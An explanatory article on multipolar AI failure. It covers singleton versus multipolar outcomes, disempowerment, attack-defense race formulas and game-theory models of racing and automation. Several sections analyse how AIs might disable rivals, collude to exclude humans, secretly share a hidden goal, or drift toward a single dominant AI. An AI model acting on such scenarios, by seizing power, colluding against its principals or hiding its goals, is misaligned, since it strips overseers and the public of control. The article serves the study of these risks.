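# Multipolar AI failure: whether competition among humans and AI systems could leave machines in control

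## What a multipolar outcome is, and the argument in outline

Multipolar AI failure is the loss of human control over the future to artificial intelligence (AI) in a world where many powerful AI systems exist and no single one is in charge. The systems would work for different companies, governments and individuals, and some might work for nobody. Some people worry that rivalry among the systems, and among their owners, would push humans out of important decisions even if hardly anyone wanted that. Others argue that rivalry would keep humans safe, because competing AIs could hold each other in check.

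Most writing about AI catastrophe describes a different scenario, in which one system becomes far more capable than everything around it, pursues goals its makers never intended, and seizes power before anybody can stop it. That scenario suggests a remedy, which is to make sure that the first very powerful system has good goals. The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, instead described several multipolar futures in which humanity dies out because of AI although "no single source of human or automated agency is the cause". Critch doubts that correcting or switching off any particular system would be enough to avert them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, likewise contrast abrupt takeover with a slow weakening of human influence over the economy, culture and states. A recent essay, *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026),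 makes the same distinction in religious terms, between one ultimate AI that controls everything and many in some rough balance.

### One power or several

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) gave the name *singleton* to a world order with a single decision-making agency at its highest level. Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and effectively control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A national government is similar within its own borders, where it collects taxes, settles who owns which land, and prevents anyone else from keeping an army.

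Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine. Even a moral code could qualify, provided that it spread to everyone and its followers favored each other strongly enough to keep it in force. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth. All singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems. So if a dozen rival AIs signed a treaty and could enforce it on each other and on everyone else, they would form a singleton while remaining separate systems.

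A *multipolar outcome*, in the sense the argument requires, is a future in which several AI systems or AI-armed groups hold comparable power and none can dictate to the rest. A town with four supermarkets of similar size is a small example, since the managers watch each other's prices but none can order another to close. The AI Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios* uses a broader definition, a scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world, which is loose enough to include the world of 1950. It points to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which has a chapter on multipolar scenarios.

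Writers differ on who the powers would be. Critch means superpowers equipped with AI, which people would lead, at least at first. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mean several superintelligences, AIs so far beyond human ability that they shape the future largely by themselves, with humans having little or no influence from the start. Much of the case for multipolar failure is an account of how a world like Critch's could turn into one where the machines are the powers.

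### Whose side an AI is on

A *principal* is the person or organization an AI acts for, as a homeowner is the principal of the estate agent who sells the house. An AI is *aligned* with its principal if it tries to do what that principal wants, and *misaligned* if it pursues something else. For example, an estate agent who talks the owner into a quick, cheap sale to collect the commission is misaligned. Most real agents fall somewhere between aligned and misaligned, and AI alignment also comes in degrees.

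An AI that is aligned in this sense is always aligned with somebody. A seller's loyal agent doesn't serve the buyer and may well harm them. For the same reason, a world in which every AI faithfully serves its own company or ministry could still go badly for people in general. In the baseline scenario of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, developers succeed in aligning AI with a given user, and people then voluntarily give AIs more and more power until the AIs control the future.

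### Three ways to fail at cooperation

A *coordination failure* is an outcome that all parties like less than another they could have reached by acting together. When the front row at a concert stands up, everyone behind has to stand to see, and the whole audience ends up less comfortable with the same view as before. The claim that humans and machines will "fail to coordinate" can refer to three separate failures of this kind.

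Humans may fail to coordinate with other humans. Two governments might both prefer to develop military AI slowly but hurry because neither trusts the other to wait. Arms races come first on Bostrom's list of problems that may have no solution without a singleton, and he notes that they are costly even when no war follows.

Humans may fail to coordinate with AIs. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales compares the two to nations that can benefit from each other's labor through war or trade. War brings large losses even for the winner, and humans under attack would fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled, so peaceful exchange might suit both sides better. They could still fail to agree on it, for instance if neither believed the other's promises.

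AIs may also fail to coordinate with each other. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that, on balance, humans would be safer in a world with many AIs than in a world with one. But they see a special danger in a world with many, where a failure to coordinate could lead to long and fruitless conflict between superintelligences, with humanity as a civilian casualty.

The word "failure" is misleading in two ways, though. First, cooperation among AIs can be worse for humans than a breakdown of it, if the AIs cooperate to divide the world among themselves and leave humans out. Second, some ways for humans to lose are not coordination failures. When a landlord evicts a tenant to sell the flat, the landlord gains and the tenant loses, and there may be no arrangement that both would have preferred. Similarly, if AIs, or the few people who own them, gained outright by cutting everyone else off, better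 communication would not help, and the people excluded would need something to bargain with.

### What it would mean for machines to dominate

Loosely, machines dominate when AI systems rather than people hold most of the world's resources and make the decisions that shape society, and no human can reverse those decisions. This can happen even if no machine wants it. Bales distinguishes several kinds of loss that this loose definition combines.

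Bales first distinguishes two notions of power. *Power-over* is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not do. *Power-to* is the capacity to do a broad range of things. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer gains power-to through the wealth it brings, and the patients gain some as well. So AIs could become immensely capable without humans becoming less capable. The inference from "AI gains power" to "humans lose it" is therefore invalid without an account of how the loss happens, such as AIs using up scarce resources or turning their abilities toward controlling people. Bales then defines three forms that human disempowerment might take.

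- *Domination*: AIs have illegitimate power over humans.
- *Incapacitation*: humans lose the capacity to build flourishing lives, which includes getting food and shelter and forming social ties.
- *Disenfranchisement*: humans lose influence over the decisions that shape civilization.

Bales designed the scheme for AIs that actively seize power, and says that interactions among many systems would need a separate paper. He notes that numerous AIs with modest goals, each taking a little, might together strip humans of what they need, much as a plague of locusts strips a field. Multipolar failure is largely of this kind. The three forms describe it reasonably well, but some cases are hard to fit into them.

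Suppose humans legally own every company, but as shareholders they receive reports they cannot understand and cast votes that change nothing. They are not incapacitated while the dividends arrive, and they are probably not dominated either, since no one gives them orders. They are plainly disenfranchised, however. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why legal ownership makes no difference. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and adds that control is relative to who has it and at what level. The shareholders still control their households but no longer control the companies. On this definition, enough disruption could also cause humans to lose control without any AI gaining it. The claim that humans are no longer in control therefore does not imply that machines dominate.

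A machine economy in which humans live comfortably off their investments is harder to judge. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy run by software copies of human brains, with biological humans living far from its cities, mostly "enjoying a comfortable retirement on their em-economy investments". Hanson calls these humans marginalized, which the economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2016), considered a bizarre use of the word. Such wealth is plausible. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's multipolar chapter, describes a world with cheap machine labor and secure property rights, where capital earns all the income and humans who own capital become very rich.

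Such pensioners are not incapacitated, but they are disenfranchised if all they do is consume. Whether they are dominated depends on whether the machines could stop the payments without answering to anybody. Bales considers a larger-scale version, in which humanity keeps Earth while AIs build a civilization across the rest of the galaxy, and leaves it somewhat open whether that counts as disempowerment. Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, distinguishes two ways of being outcompeted, dying out and surviving with an ever smaller share of the world's wealth. He regards even the milder one as a disaster because of all that the lost resources could have made possible. The disagreement is partly about what the word "disempowerment" covers and partly about the factual question of what would keep the machines paying.

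People ruled by a benevolent AI may or may not count as disempowered. Bales cites the case of an honorable basketball coach, who directs the players with their consent and for their good, and whom nobody would accuse of disempowering them. If the AI resembles the coach, its power may be legitimate. A stricter tradition in political philosophy, which Bales associates with Philip Pettit, holds that anyone able to rule others against their interests dominates them, even without using that ability. By that standard, even a benevolent AI dominates the people it rules. In either case, people are disenfranchised if the AI rather than any human process sets society's course. Some would welcome this. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humans are selfish and often incompetent, that an aligned AI might increase their effective control over events, and that refusing to hand over decisions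 to it could be a grave mistake.

If the people can take the decisions back, they have delegated them, as patients do with surgeons. *Disempowerment* is humans' lasting loss of the ability to steer what happens to them, whether or not they survive or live in comfort. All three cases count as disempowerment once the people can no longer take the decisions back. The definition leaves open how bad the loss is, and reasonable people will disagree about that in the case of the kindly AI.

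### Where the argument came from

Bostrom's 2004 essay is an early statement of the argument, and it is more about evolution than rogue machines. He imagines *uploads*, human minds copied into computers, that start to outsource their mental abilities, from arithmetic to judgment about how to live, because specialist modules perform them better. Uploads that still do their own thinking gradually lose out to more efficient competitors. The process could produce a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious.

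Bostrom meant to challenge the assumption that evolution, left alone, leads somewhere good, not to predict this outcome. If some agents choose a worthwhile life while others choose whatever spreads fastest, the fast spreaders win even if they start as a small minority, so private restraint is useless. Bostrom thinks it hopeless to rely on preventing such agents from arising, since some people alive now would happily copy themselves and give up leisure for an advantage. That leaves changing what success requires, for example by taxing agents that outsource their mental functions and subsidizing those that keep their minds whole, and only a singleton could do that reliably. The one exception he concedes is that, in a struggle among shifting alliances, less efficient agents might secure a permanent place in the winning coalition if its members could bind themselves for good.

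The blogger Scott Alexander popularized the idea in "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), which uses the ancient god Moloch as a symbol for systems that everyone hates but keeps going. When people compete for one thing, whoever sacrifices something else of value to get more of it pulls ahead, and the rest must make the same sacrifice or drop out. Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that competition at the largest scales has so far been the only robust cure for systems that rot from within, and that global governance may rot too.

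Alexander's 2016 post *Ascended Economy?*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, illustrates the idea with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a business-running program. Each change raises profits. Then an automated fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated firms. In the extreme case, one company makes mining robots out of steel, another uses those robots to get steel, and both expand forever without serving anyone.

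Alexander himself acknowledged that a closed loop could form only by accident, because the first companies must sell to humans, later ones must sell to those companies, and humans put up the original capital. But he worried about long supply chains. If a hundred layers of companies stood between a mine and a human customer, each slightly at odds with the next, the last could be serving something very strange. Alexander did not expect this future, because he thought superintelligence would emerge from a laboratory before such an economy could develop. Critch later credited the idea as a forerunner of his own "production web", a network of automated companies that comes to need nothing from humans.

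### The argument in five premises

None of these writers sets the argument out as a list. Put together, their accounts come to this:

1. Several AI systems, or groups armed with them, will hold comparable power.
2. The people who own them will not agree to slow down.
3. Competition will move decisions and resources from humans to machines, by displacement, selection, collusion or war.
4. Humans will then lack the *leverage* to keep a share, meaning anything they could withhold from the AIs, or any cost they could impose, if no agreement is reached.
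5. The loss will be permanent.

The conclusion needs all five premises, so doubt about any of them lowers its probability. Premise 3 lists four routes, and only one has to hold. Critics who refute the war scenario have therefore not refuted the one about companies. The routes also depend on the other premises to very different degrees.

| Route | How control passes to machines | Must AIs be misaligned with their own principals? | Premises that carry most weight |
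|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Managers and officials hand over decisions because rivals who do so get ahead | No | 2 and 4 |
| Selection | The AIs that expand and copy themselves fastest end up with most resources | No; one owner who wants expansion is enough | 2 and 5 |
| Collusion | AIs with different principals strike deals with each other and leave humans out | Yes, and many of them | 1 and 4 |
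| War | AI-armed rivals destroy human institutions, or hand command to machines in order to win | No | 1 and 2 |

Displacement needs only a weak form of premise 1, because a thousand rival firms would face the same pressure to automate even if they all rented copies of one developer's AI. Collusion hardly requires the owners to have raced, since AIs built slowly might also conspire if their makers had misjudged them. Leverage barely matters in a sufficiently destructive war, which can kill bystanders even when the parties had strong reasons to keep them alive. If premise 1 fails completely, the remaining scenario is the older one in which a single AI takes over.

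Permanence is harder to establish here than in that older story. Bostrom thinks a singleton might be stable forever because it could suppress every challenger. In a divided world, failures tend to correct themselves. A stagnant state falls behind, its people leave, and its neighbors' success gives reformers a model. Bales also allows that the loss might be temporary, if AIs controlled humans only while human labor was still useful to them or human resistance was still dangerous, and then left them alone. Someone who holds premise 5 has to explain why such corrections would stop working for people. The most likely explanation is that these corrections work through competition, and humans would no longer be competing by then.

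## Whether there would be many powerful AIs or only one

The first premise of the argument is that several AI systems, or groups armed with them, will hold comparable power. The question behind it is how likely one AI is to end up supreme, given that at least one artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists and seeks power. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call this question the *polarity problem*, and they call supremacy by one AI a unipolar outcome. AGI here means an AI that can make strategic plans across many fields.

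The question does not arise if people never build such an AI, or if they learn to detect and disable each one that appears. It also leaves out a government or company that becomes supreme with the help of obedient AI. That would be a singleton too, so the premise would be false. Whether the singleton is an AI or a human organization, it has to get far enough ahead to stop everyone else from catching up.

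### A race between attack and defense

An AI with ambitious goals has a reason to disable any rival that might later get in its way, and the easiest time to do so is before the rival can defend itself. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turn this thought into a simple formula. One AI reaches the point where it can start planning an attack, and a second AI reaches that point after some lag. An attack permanently disempowers a rival that has no defense in place, while a finished defense holds for good. The first AI then wins if

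attack time < lag + defense time

For example, suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defense takes 10, and the second AI is 15 days behind. Its defense is ready on day 25, so both survive. If the second AI is 25 days behind, its defense is ready on day 35, five days too late. If the defense took as long to prepare as the attack, the second AI would lose with any lag at all.

Nobody knows how long the lag, an attack or a defense would last, and the result depends heavily on the estimates. If we expect the lag to last months and attacks and defenses to take days, the formula gives a 92% or higher chance of a single winner. In another example, the lag averages ten times the attack time, and one AI almost certainly wins. If an attack takes about twice as long as the lag and defense is quick, the probability drops to about 0.3%.

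Attack may be quicker than defense, at least in computer security. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, so if each side can find only one, they will probably find different ones and the attack will succeed. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, recently tested a related weakness in the Firefox browser using an *open-weight* model, one whose files anybody can download and run. The model studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and worked backward to build attacks on six versions, for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Firefox's developers had already repaired the flaws, but they were still too slow, because a repair also has to reach the machines it protects. The researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome. A defender with enough resources to find nearly every flaw might also reverse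 the advantage.

An AI that could win might still decide not to attack. If a failed attack would bring retaliation or cut it off from trade, the AI needs a good chance of success before attacking. It also needs to know that it is ahead, and it may have little idea what competing developers are running in private. More rivals make an attack less attractive, since the attacker has to beat all of them. If it had a 90% chance of beating each of ten rivals, and the contests were independent, its chance of beating all ten would be only about 35%. The contests would probably not be independent, though, because rivals often run the same software and one flaw could expose them all.

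### What a six-month lead would be worth

AI that helps to build better AI could make even a short lead valuable. In Bostrom's example, a project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to AI that does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead then reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival has AI that does most of the work of improving itself. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein disagree that changes in the rate of improvement matter, because their formula includes only the lag, the attack time and the defense time. But they allow that such changes would matter if victory depended on how much more capable one side was, which seems likely in any real conflict.

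Recent data gives a rough idea of the sizes involved. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments. Each model designed experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research, a second AI wrote the code and ran them, and the first then decided what to try next. Models were scored on their efficiency relative to the best human expert on each problem, so a model that reached the expert's result with half the computing time scored two. The best model scored 2.3. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

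If efficiency doubles every *D* months, a lead of *L* months makes a developer 2 to the power *L*/*D* times as efficient as its rival. With a three-month doubling time, a six-month lead is two doublings, or a factor of four. This estimate has a wide margin of error, and other measures of progress give much smaller advantages.

| Measure | Doubling time | Value of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental efficiency since December 2025, best estimate | 3.0 months | 4 times |
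| The same, slow end of the 95% interval | 5.0 months | 2.3 times |
| The same, fast end of the 95% interval | 1.7 months | 11.5 times |
| Experimental efficiency from 2023 to December 2025 | 14.0 months | 1.3 times |
| Quality of the final result, 2023 to 2026 | 14.6 months | 1.3 times |

If efficiency doubles every three months, a developer with a six-month lead stays four times as efficient as its rival. That ratio grows only if the doubling time keeps shrinking. At a doubling time of one month, the same lead would make the developer 64 times as efficient. The main worry about AI improving AI is that the difference in ability can become enormous even if the lag in months stays the same.

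A follower could buy four times as many chips to make up the difference, but that would only partly help, because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. However, the test problems were small and had clear scores, unlike much of the research at a leading laboratory. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by roughly half, although with so few problems that drop could be chance. They also found no truly new component in the 540 submissions they classified.

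Turning such a lead into control of the world would take several more steps. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and needs a new weapon or hacking method to disable its rivals. If a follower's AI would need a year to invent it, a leader with four times the research efficiency might need three months, well within its lead. But if the leader must then spend a year building factories, the total is fifteen months, and a rival starting six months late has nine months to prepare a defense. These numbers are only illustrative, and research efficiency is not the same as power. But they show why people tend to expect one winner if they think a decisive attack would consist of software, and several if they think it would need new hardware.

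Computing hardware grows more slowly than efficiency does in the example. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the amount of new AI computing capacity added worldwide doubles about every nine months. A leader that wanted far more chips than everyone else would have to compete for the output of existing plants or spend years building new ones, and its rivals would probably notice. But they might not be able to do much about it if the leader's AI had already found a way to do more with its existing chips.

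Whether a leading AI took control would also depend on its willingness to use its advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not come to rule the world. It had few bombs at first, and its leaders did not want another war. An AI that cared only about its own goals might be less reluctant to start one.

### How close the developers are

The main argument for expecting several powerful AIs is that knowledge spreads quickly. Researchers change jobs, companies publish results, and a competitor who learns that something is possible can skip the dead ends. The gaps between projects are also likely to be smaller when there are more of them. A sudden breakthrough could still open a wide gap if nobody else understood it for a while.

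The leading American companies are currently close in capability. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI had tied at 169 points on Epoch's index of general capability, with Google's at 166. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174 in November. Epoch AI equates an eight-point gap between open-weight and other models with about four months, so a five-point lead would be roughly ten weeks. Jaffe and Sherburn find that experimental efficiency doubles with every 4.6 points on the same index, so a five-point lead would also mean about twice the efficiency.

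Even that lead may have shrunk quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked it second to Fable 5.2 and just ahead of Google's best model. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first on another benchmark, which covers fields such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity. Because the order changes with the benchmark and the subject, it is hard to identify one dominant AI. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found an earlier OpenAI model ahead in mathematics but behind Anthropic's in programming.

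Countries are further apart in AI than companies are. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If the US government took control of the American laboratories, perhaps in an emergency, several separate powers would at once become one, and the outcome would depend on whether China and others could still hold out against it.

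Open-weight models make it harder for anyone to keep AI to themselves, because a developer can't take back files that people have already downloaded. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far these models lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its files came out on November 4. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind.

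Other tests show longer lags. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a larger gap in the skills that would matter most in an attack. *How far behind are open models?* compared results across 17 benchmarks and put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may be the better guide, since developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions already on the internet.

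All these comparisons use publicly available models, and the most capable models are not public. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released, and that staff are discussing whether to keep future ones for internal use only. An Anthropic mathematician used one of these unreleased models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 150 years.

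The gap between two companies' public models therefore depends partly on what each company chose to release and when. The gap between their private models could be larger or smaller. Open-weight models almost certainly lag further behind than they appear to. If the leading companies stopped releasing their best models, open-weight models would appear to catch up, even while the best private models pulled further ahead.

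### One model with many owners

A million copies of one model working for rival owners could be a million small powers or a single very large one. Some might negotiate for a shipping line, some for the port that charges it fees, and others might do the planning for two navies that are hostile to each other.

*Paths to failure* (O'Connell, Ishan and colleagues), a preliminary map of how AI might become uncontrollable, counts AIs by their goals. Systems that pursue the same goal are one AI, however many machines they run on, and systems with different goals are several. By this definition, copies of a model that faithfully serve different owners are separate AIs, since the shipping line's copy seeks low fees and the port's seeks high ones. But if training had left every copy with the same private goal, they would be one AI, and the two admirals might wrongly believe that their systems balanced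 each other.

This rule is difficult to apply because nobody can yet reliably determine a model's goals, and a copy might mostly serve its owner while slightly favoring something else. It may be more useful to ask who could make all the copies act together. If they run on the developer's computers, the developer can change or withdraw all of them, which gives it power over both navies. It can't do this to open-weight copies running on the owners' own machines. The copies might also act together without human help, though their shared origin does not prove that they would.

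Copies of an AI also share its weaknesses. An attack that defeats one will probably defeat the rest, so a million copies may offer little more protection against a takeover than one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore think that greater variety among AIs would make a single winner less likely, although it might also make it harder to align them all with the same method.

Whether a million copies of one AI count as many powers or one probably depends on the danger being considered. If the danger is that companies will replace people to keep up with each other, there are as many powers as there are owners, because the owners are still competing. If the danger is that AIs might turn on their owners, the copies could already be a single power.

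### Whether a balance would last

Even if several powers emerge, that arrangement may not last. O'Connell and colleagues propose a *singleton attractor hypothesis*, according to which all AI systems eventually serve a single goal, however many powers there were at the start. They divide possible worlds by whether humans or AIs are in charge and by whether there is one dominant power or many. They classify the present as a world with many powers and humans in charge, and they think every arrangement except a single dominant AI is unstable.

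They reason that AIs able to improve themselves would do so at different speeds, and that power would shift to the fastest. Suppose two start out equal, and one doubles its abilities every three months and the other every four. After two years the first has doubled eight times and the second six, so the first is four times as capable, and after four years it is sixteen times as capable. A human-led power that won would not be safe either, because its leaders would rely more and more on their AI until they were figureheads.

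An AI that was better than another at everything could still profit from trading with it, because it would have a limited number of chips. Similarly, a surgeon who types faster than any secretary still does well to hire one, because an hour of typing is an hour away from surgery. O'Connell and colleagues' further claim, that a more intelligent AI would gain nothing from cooperating with a less intelligent one because it could learn any skill the other had, is therefore not right as it stands. The more intelligent AI might profit more by seizing the other's chips, though, if that were easy and safe. The hypothesis therefore requires easy conquest as well as unequal intelligence.

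The main reply is that balances of power have lasted a very long time. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, notes that human civilization has always had several powers, even after the Cold War, when other nations and corporations could still check the United States. He assumes this will continue in the coming decades but does not defend it as a prediction. History offers some support for the assumption. When Napoleon came close to dominating Europe, the other states combined against him. But in ancient China, seven kingdoms fought for more than two centuries until one of them, Qin, conquered the rest. No one has ever conquered the whole world, in large part because of distance and slow communications, which would hinder an AI much less.

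O'Connell and colleagues would answer that past rivals could not enlarge their own minds. This is a serious point, but the example of the two AIs works only if the slower one learns nothing from the faster. If it can copy what works, it stays a fixed number of months behind and the ratio stops growing. So far, followers have kept up, and their lag has shown no clear trend. In Raschka's data, notable open-weight models were 71 days behind in 2024, 130 days behind in early 2025, and between 64 and 175 days behind in 2026. The gap could widen if the leaders kept their best models private or made progress that nobody else could follow.

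The rest of the argument also doesn't require a permanent balance of power. If several powers competed for only ten or twenty years before one prevailed, they might still hand most decisions to machines in that time. The winner would then take over a world that humans had already stopped running. The first premise is therefore plausible for the near future, where the evidence supports it, but much less certain for the long run.

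## Why rival companies and states might fail to slow down

The second premise is that the owners of powerful AI systems will not agree to slow down, even if none of them is reckless. A company may believe the whole industry is moving too fast and still see no point in stopping alone, since its rivals would pass it and the danger would be about the same. Whether anyone could persuade it to stop depends on what it would do if it were sure the others were stopping too.

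### Two games with different remedies

Suppose companies A and B each choose between slowing down to test their AI and racing ahead. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is how good the outcome is for A, and the second is how good it is for B. The first table shows a *prisoner's dilemma*.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

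If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Racing is therefore best for A whatever B does, which makes it A's *dominant strategy*. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing down.

Suppose that winning alone is worth less than a shared slowdown, perhaps because an AI built in a hurry might kill the winner too. Changing the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2 produces an *assurance game*.

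| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A wants to do whatever B does. Both might slow down, or both might race because each expects the other to. With these numbers, A should slow down if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. If being left behind were much worse, at −8 instead of 0, A would need to be more than 90% sure. So two companies that would both rather slow down may still race because each fears being left behind.

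The two games have different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma, promises have to be enforced, because each company does better by breaking its promise even if it fully trusts the other. A fine of more than one point for racing would make slowing down the better choice whatever the other company does, provided that somebody could detect the racing and collect the fine. In an assurance game, each company only needs good reason to believe that the other has slowed down, which inspections or published test results might provide.

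Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma can also become easier when the same players meet repeatedly. If B would answer any cheating by racing forever, A gains one point by cheating now and loses two in every later round. Cheating then benefits A only if the chance of each further round is below one in three. Two gas stations on the same corner can keep prices high for years this way. But B can retaliate only if there is a later round, and there might not be one if the winner of an AI race could stop everyone else from catching up.

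### A race in which cutting corners helps

In practice companies choose how much safety to give up, which is a finer choice than whether to race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small mathematical model of that choice. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the model has five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, or skill at building AI. Chance sets it anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
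- *s* is the level of safety that a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *μ* also measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When it is large, skipping precautions rarely changes who wins.
- *e* is enmity. At 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds. At 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

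Suppose two teams have *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If they choose the same level of safety, each wins half the time. A team that lowers its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by one point. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* to it, the chance that the AI works, so it gains 0.01 × *s*. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now one point more likely to cause a disaster, so it loses 0.01 × ½. Each team therefore gains by cutting safety as long as *s* is above one half, and both stop cutting when *s* reaches one half.

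The result is a 50% chance of disaster. Each team can expect a payoff of 0.25, since it wins half the time and succeeds in half of those cases. If both had kept to full safety, each could have expected 0.5. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, a situation in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. For any number of teams that don't know their capabilities, the equilibrium level of safety is

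*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or 1 if the fraction is greater than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Weight of skill (*μ*) | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
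| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity between teams lowers the risk of disaster in every case. More teams usually raise the risk, which supports merging projects, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and having more teams makes a weak winner less likely. For example, if skill matters a great deal (*μ* = 5) and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%.

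Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when nobody knows how capable anyone is. To see why, suppose all capabilities are public, enmity is 1, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by dropping to just under 0.2, and it would prefer an almost 20% chance of success to certain defeat. The leader therefore has to drop to 0.3, where the second team could not overtake it even by taking no precautions. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, so a leader with a narrow lead takes fewer precautions.

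Real developers are probably closest to the case in which capabilities are public, since benchmarks rank new models within weeks. They know less about rivals' unreleased models, and under the race model that uncertainty could make them either more careful or less, depending on how hostile they are to each other.

Secrecy about capabilities also makes an assurance game harder to solve, because each side has to see that the other is being careful. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can get in the way of trust. A company could in principle reveal its precautions and hide its capabilities, but competitors can learn quite a lot about what a model can do from, for example, a report on whether it can help people break into power stations.

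The model assumes a single race with a single winner, and that every precaution slows a team down, so its percentages are not forecasts. Some precautions don't slow a team down, because customers also want an AI that follows instructions and doesn't delete their files. Developers also release many AI systems and can learn from small accidents before a large one. The model shows how teams that all fear a disaster can still make one likely, but it can't be used to judge how close the real race is to that situation.

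### When every firm automates and all of them lose

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a similar trap that involves layoffs rather than safety. Firms in the model replace workers with AI but rely on workers as customers. A firm that automates a job keeps all the savings on wages, but the laid-off worker then spends less, and every firm in the industry shares the lost sales.

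For example, suppose a task costs $100 in wages and $30 with AI, so automating it saves $70. The worker makes up 30% of the lost wages elsewhere and would have spent half of the remaining $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If seven firms share that loss equally, the one that automated the task bears only $5 of it.

Some tasks are harder to automate than others. Suppose the cost of fitting AI to each additional task rises steadily, from nothing for the easiest to $100 for the hardest. Each firm gains $65 from automating a task, after subtracting its own share of the lost sales from its saving, so it automates the 65% of tasks that cost less than that. If the firms decided together, they would count all $35 of the lost sales and stop at 35%. Profit per task would then rise by about $6, rather than by less than $2 at 65%. Workers would also lose far fewer jobs.

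When AI can automate every task equally easily, the model can become a simple prisoner's dilemma. Suppose automating a task saves a firm $40 but destroys $60 of sales, and two firms share the lost sales equally. A firm that automates alone gains $10, and its rival loses $30. If both automate, each loses $20. Yet each firm is better off automating whether or not the other does.

The firms in this model see the danger, but discussing it does not help them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore avoid calling the problem a coordination failure, a term they reserve for games that communication could solve, such as the assurance game. It is still a coordination failure in the broader sense, since every firm would be better off if all of them held back. A pact among four of the seven firms would have limited effect, because they would take account of only four-sevenths of the lost sales. Each would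 still be tempted to break the pact, and none could easily check how much the others had automated.

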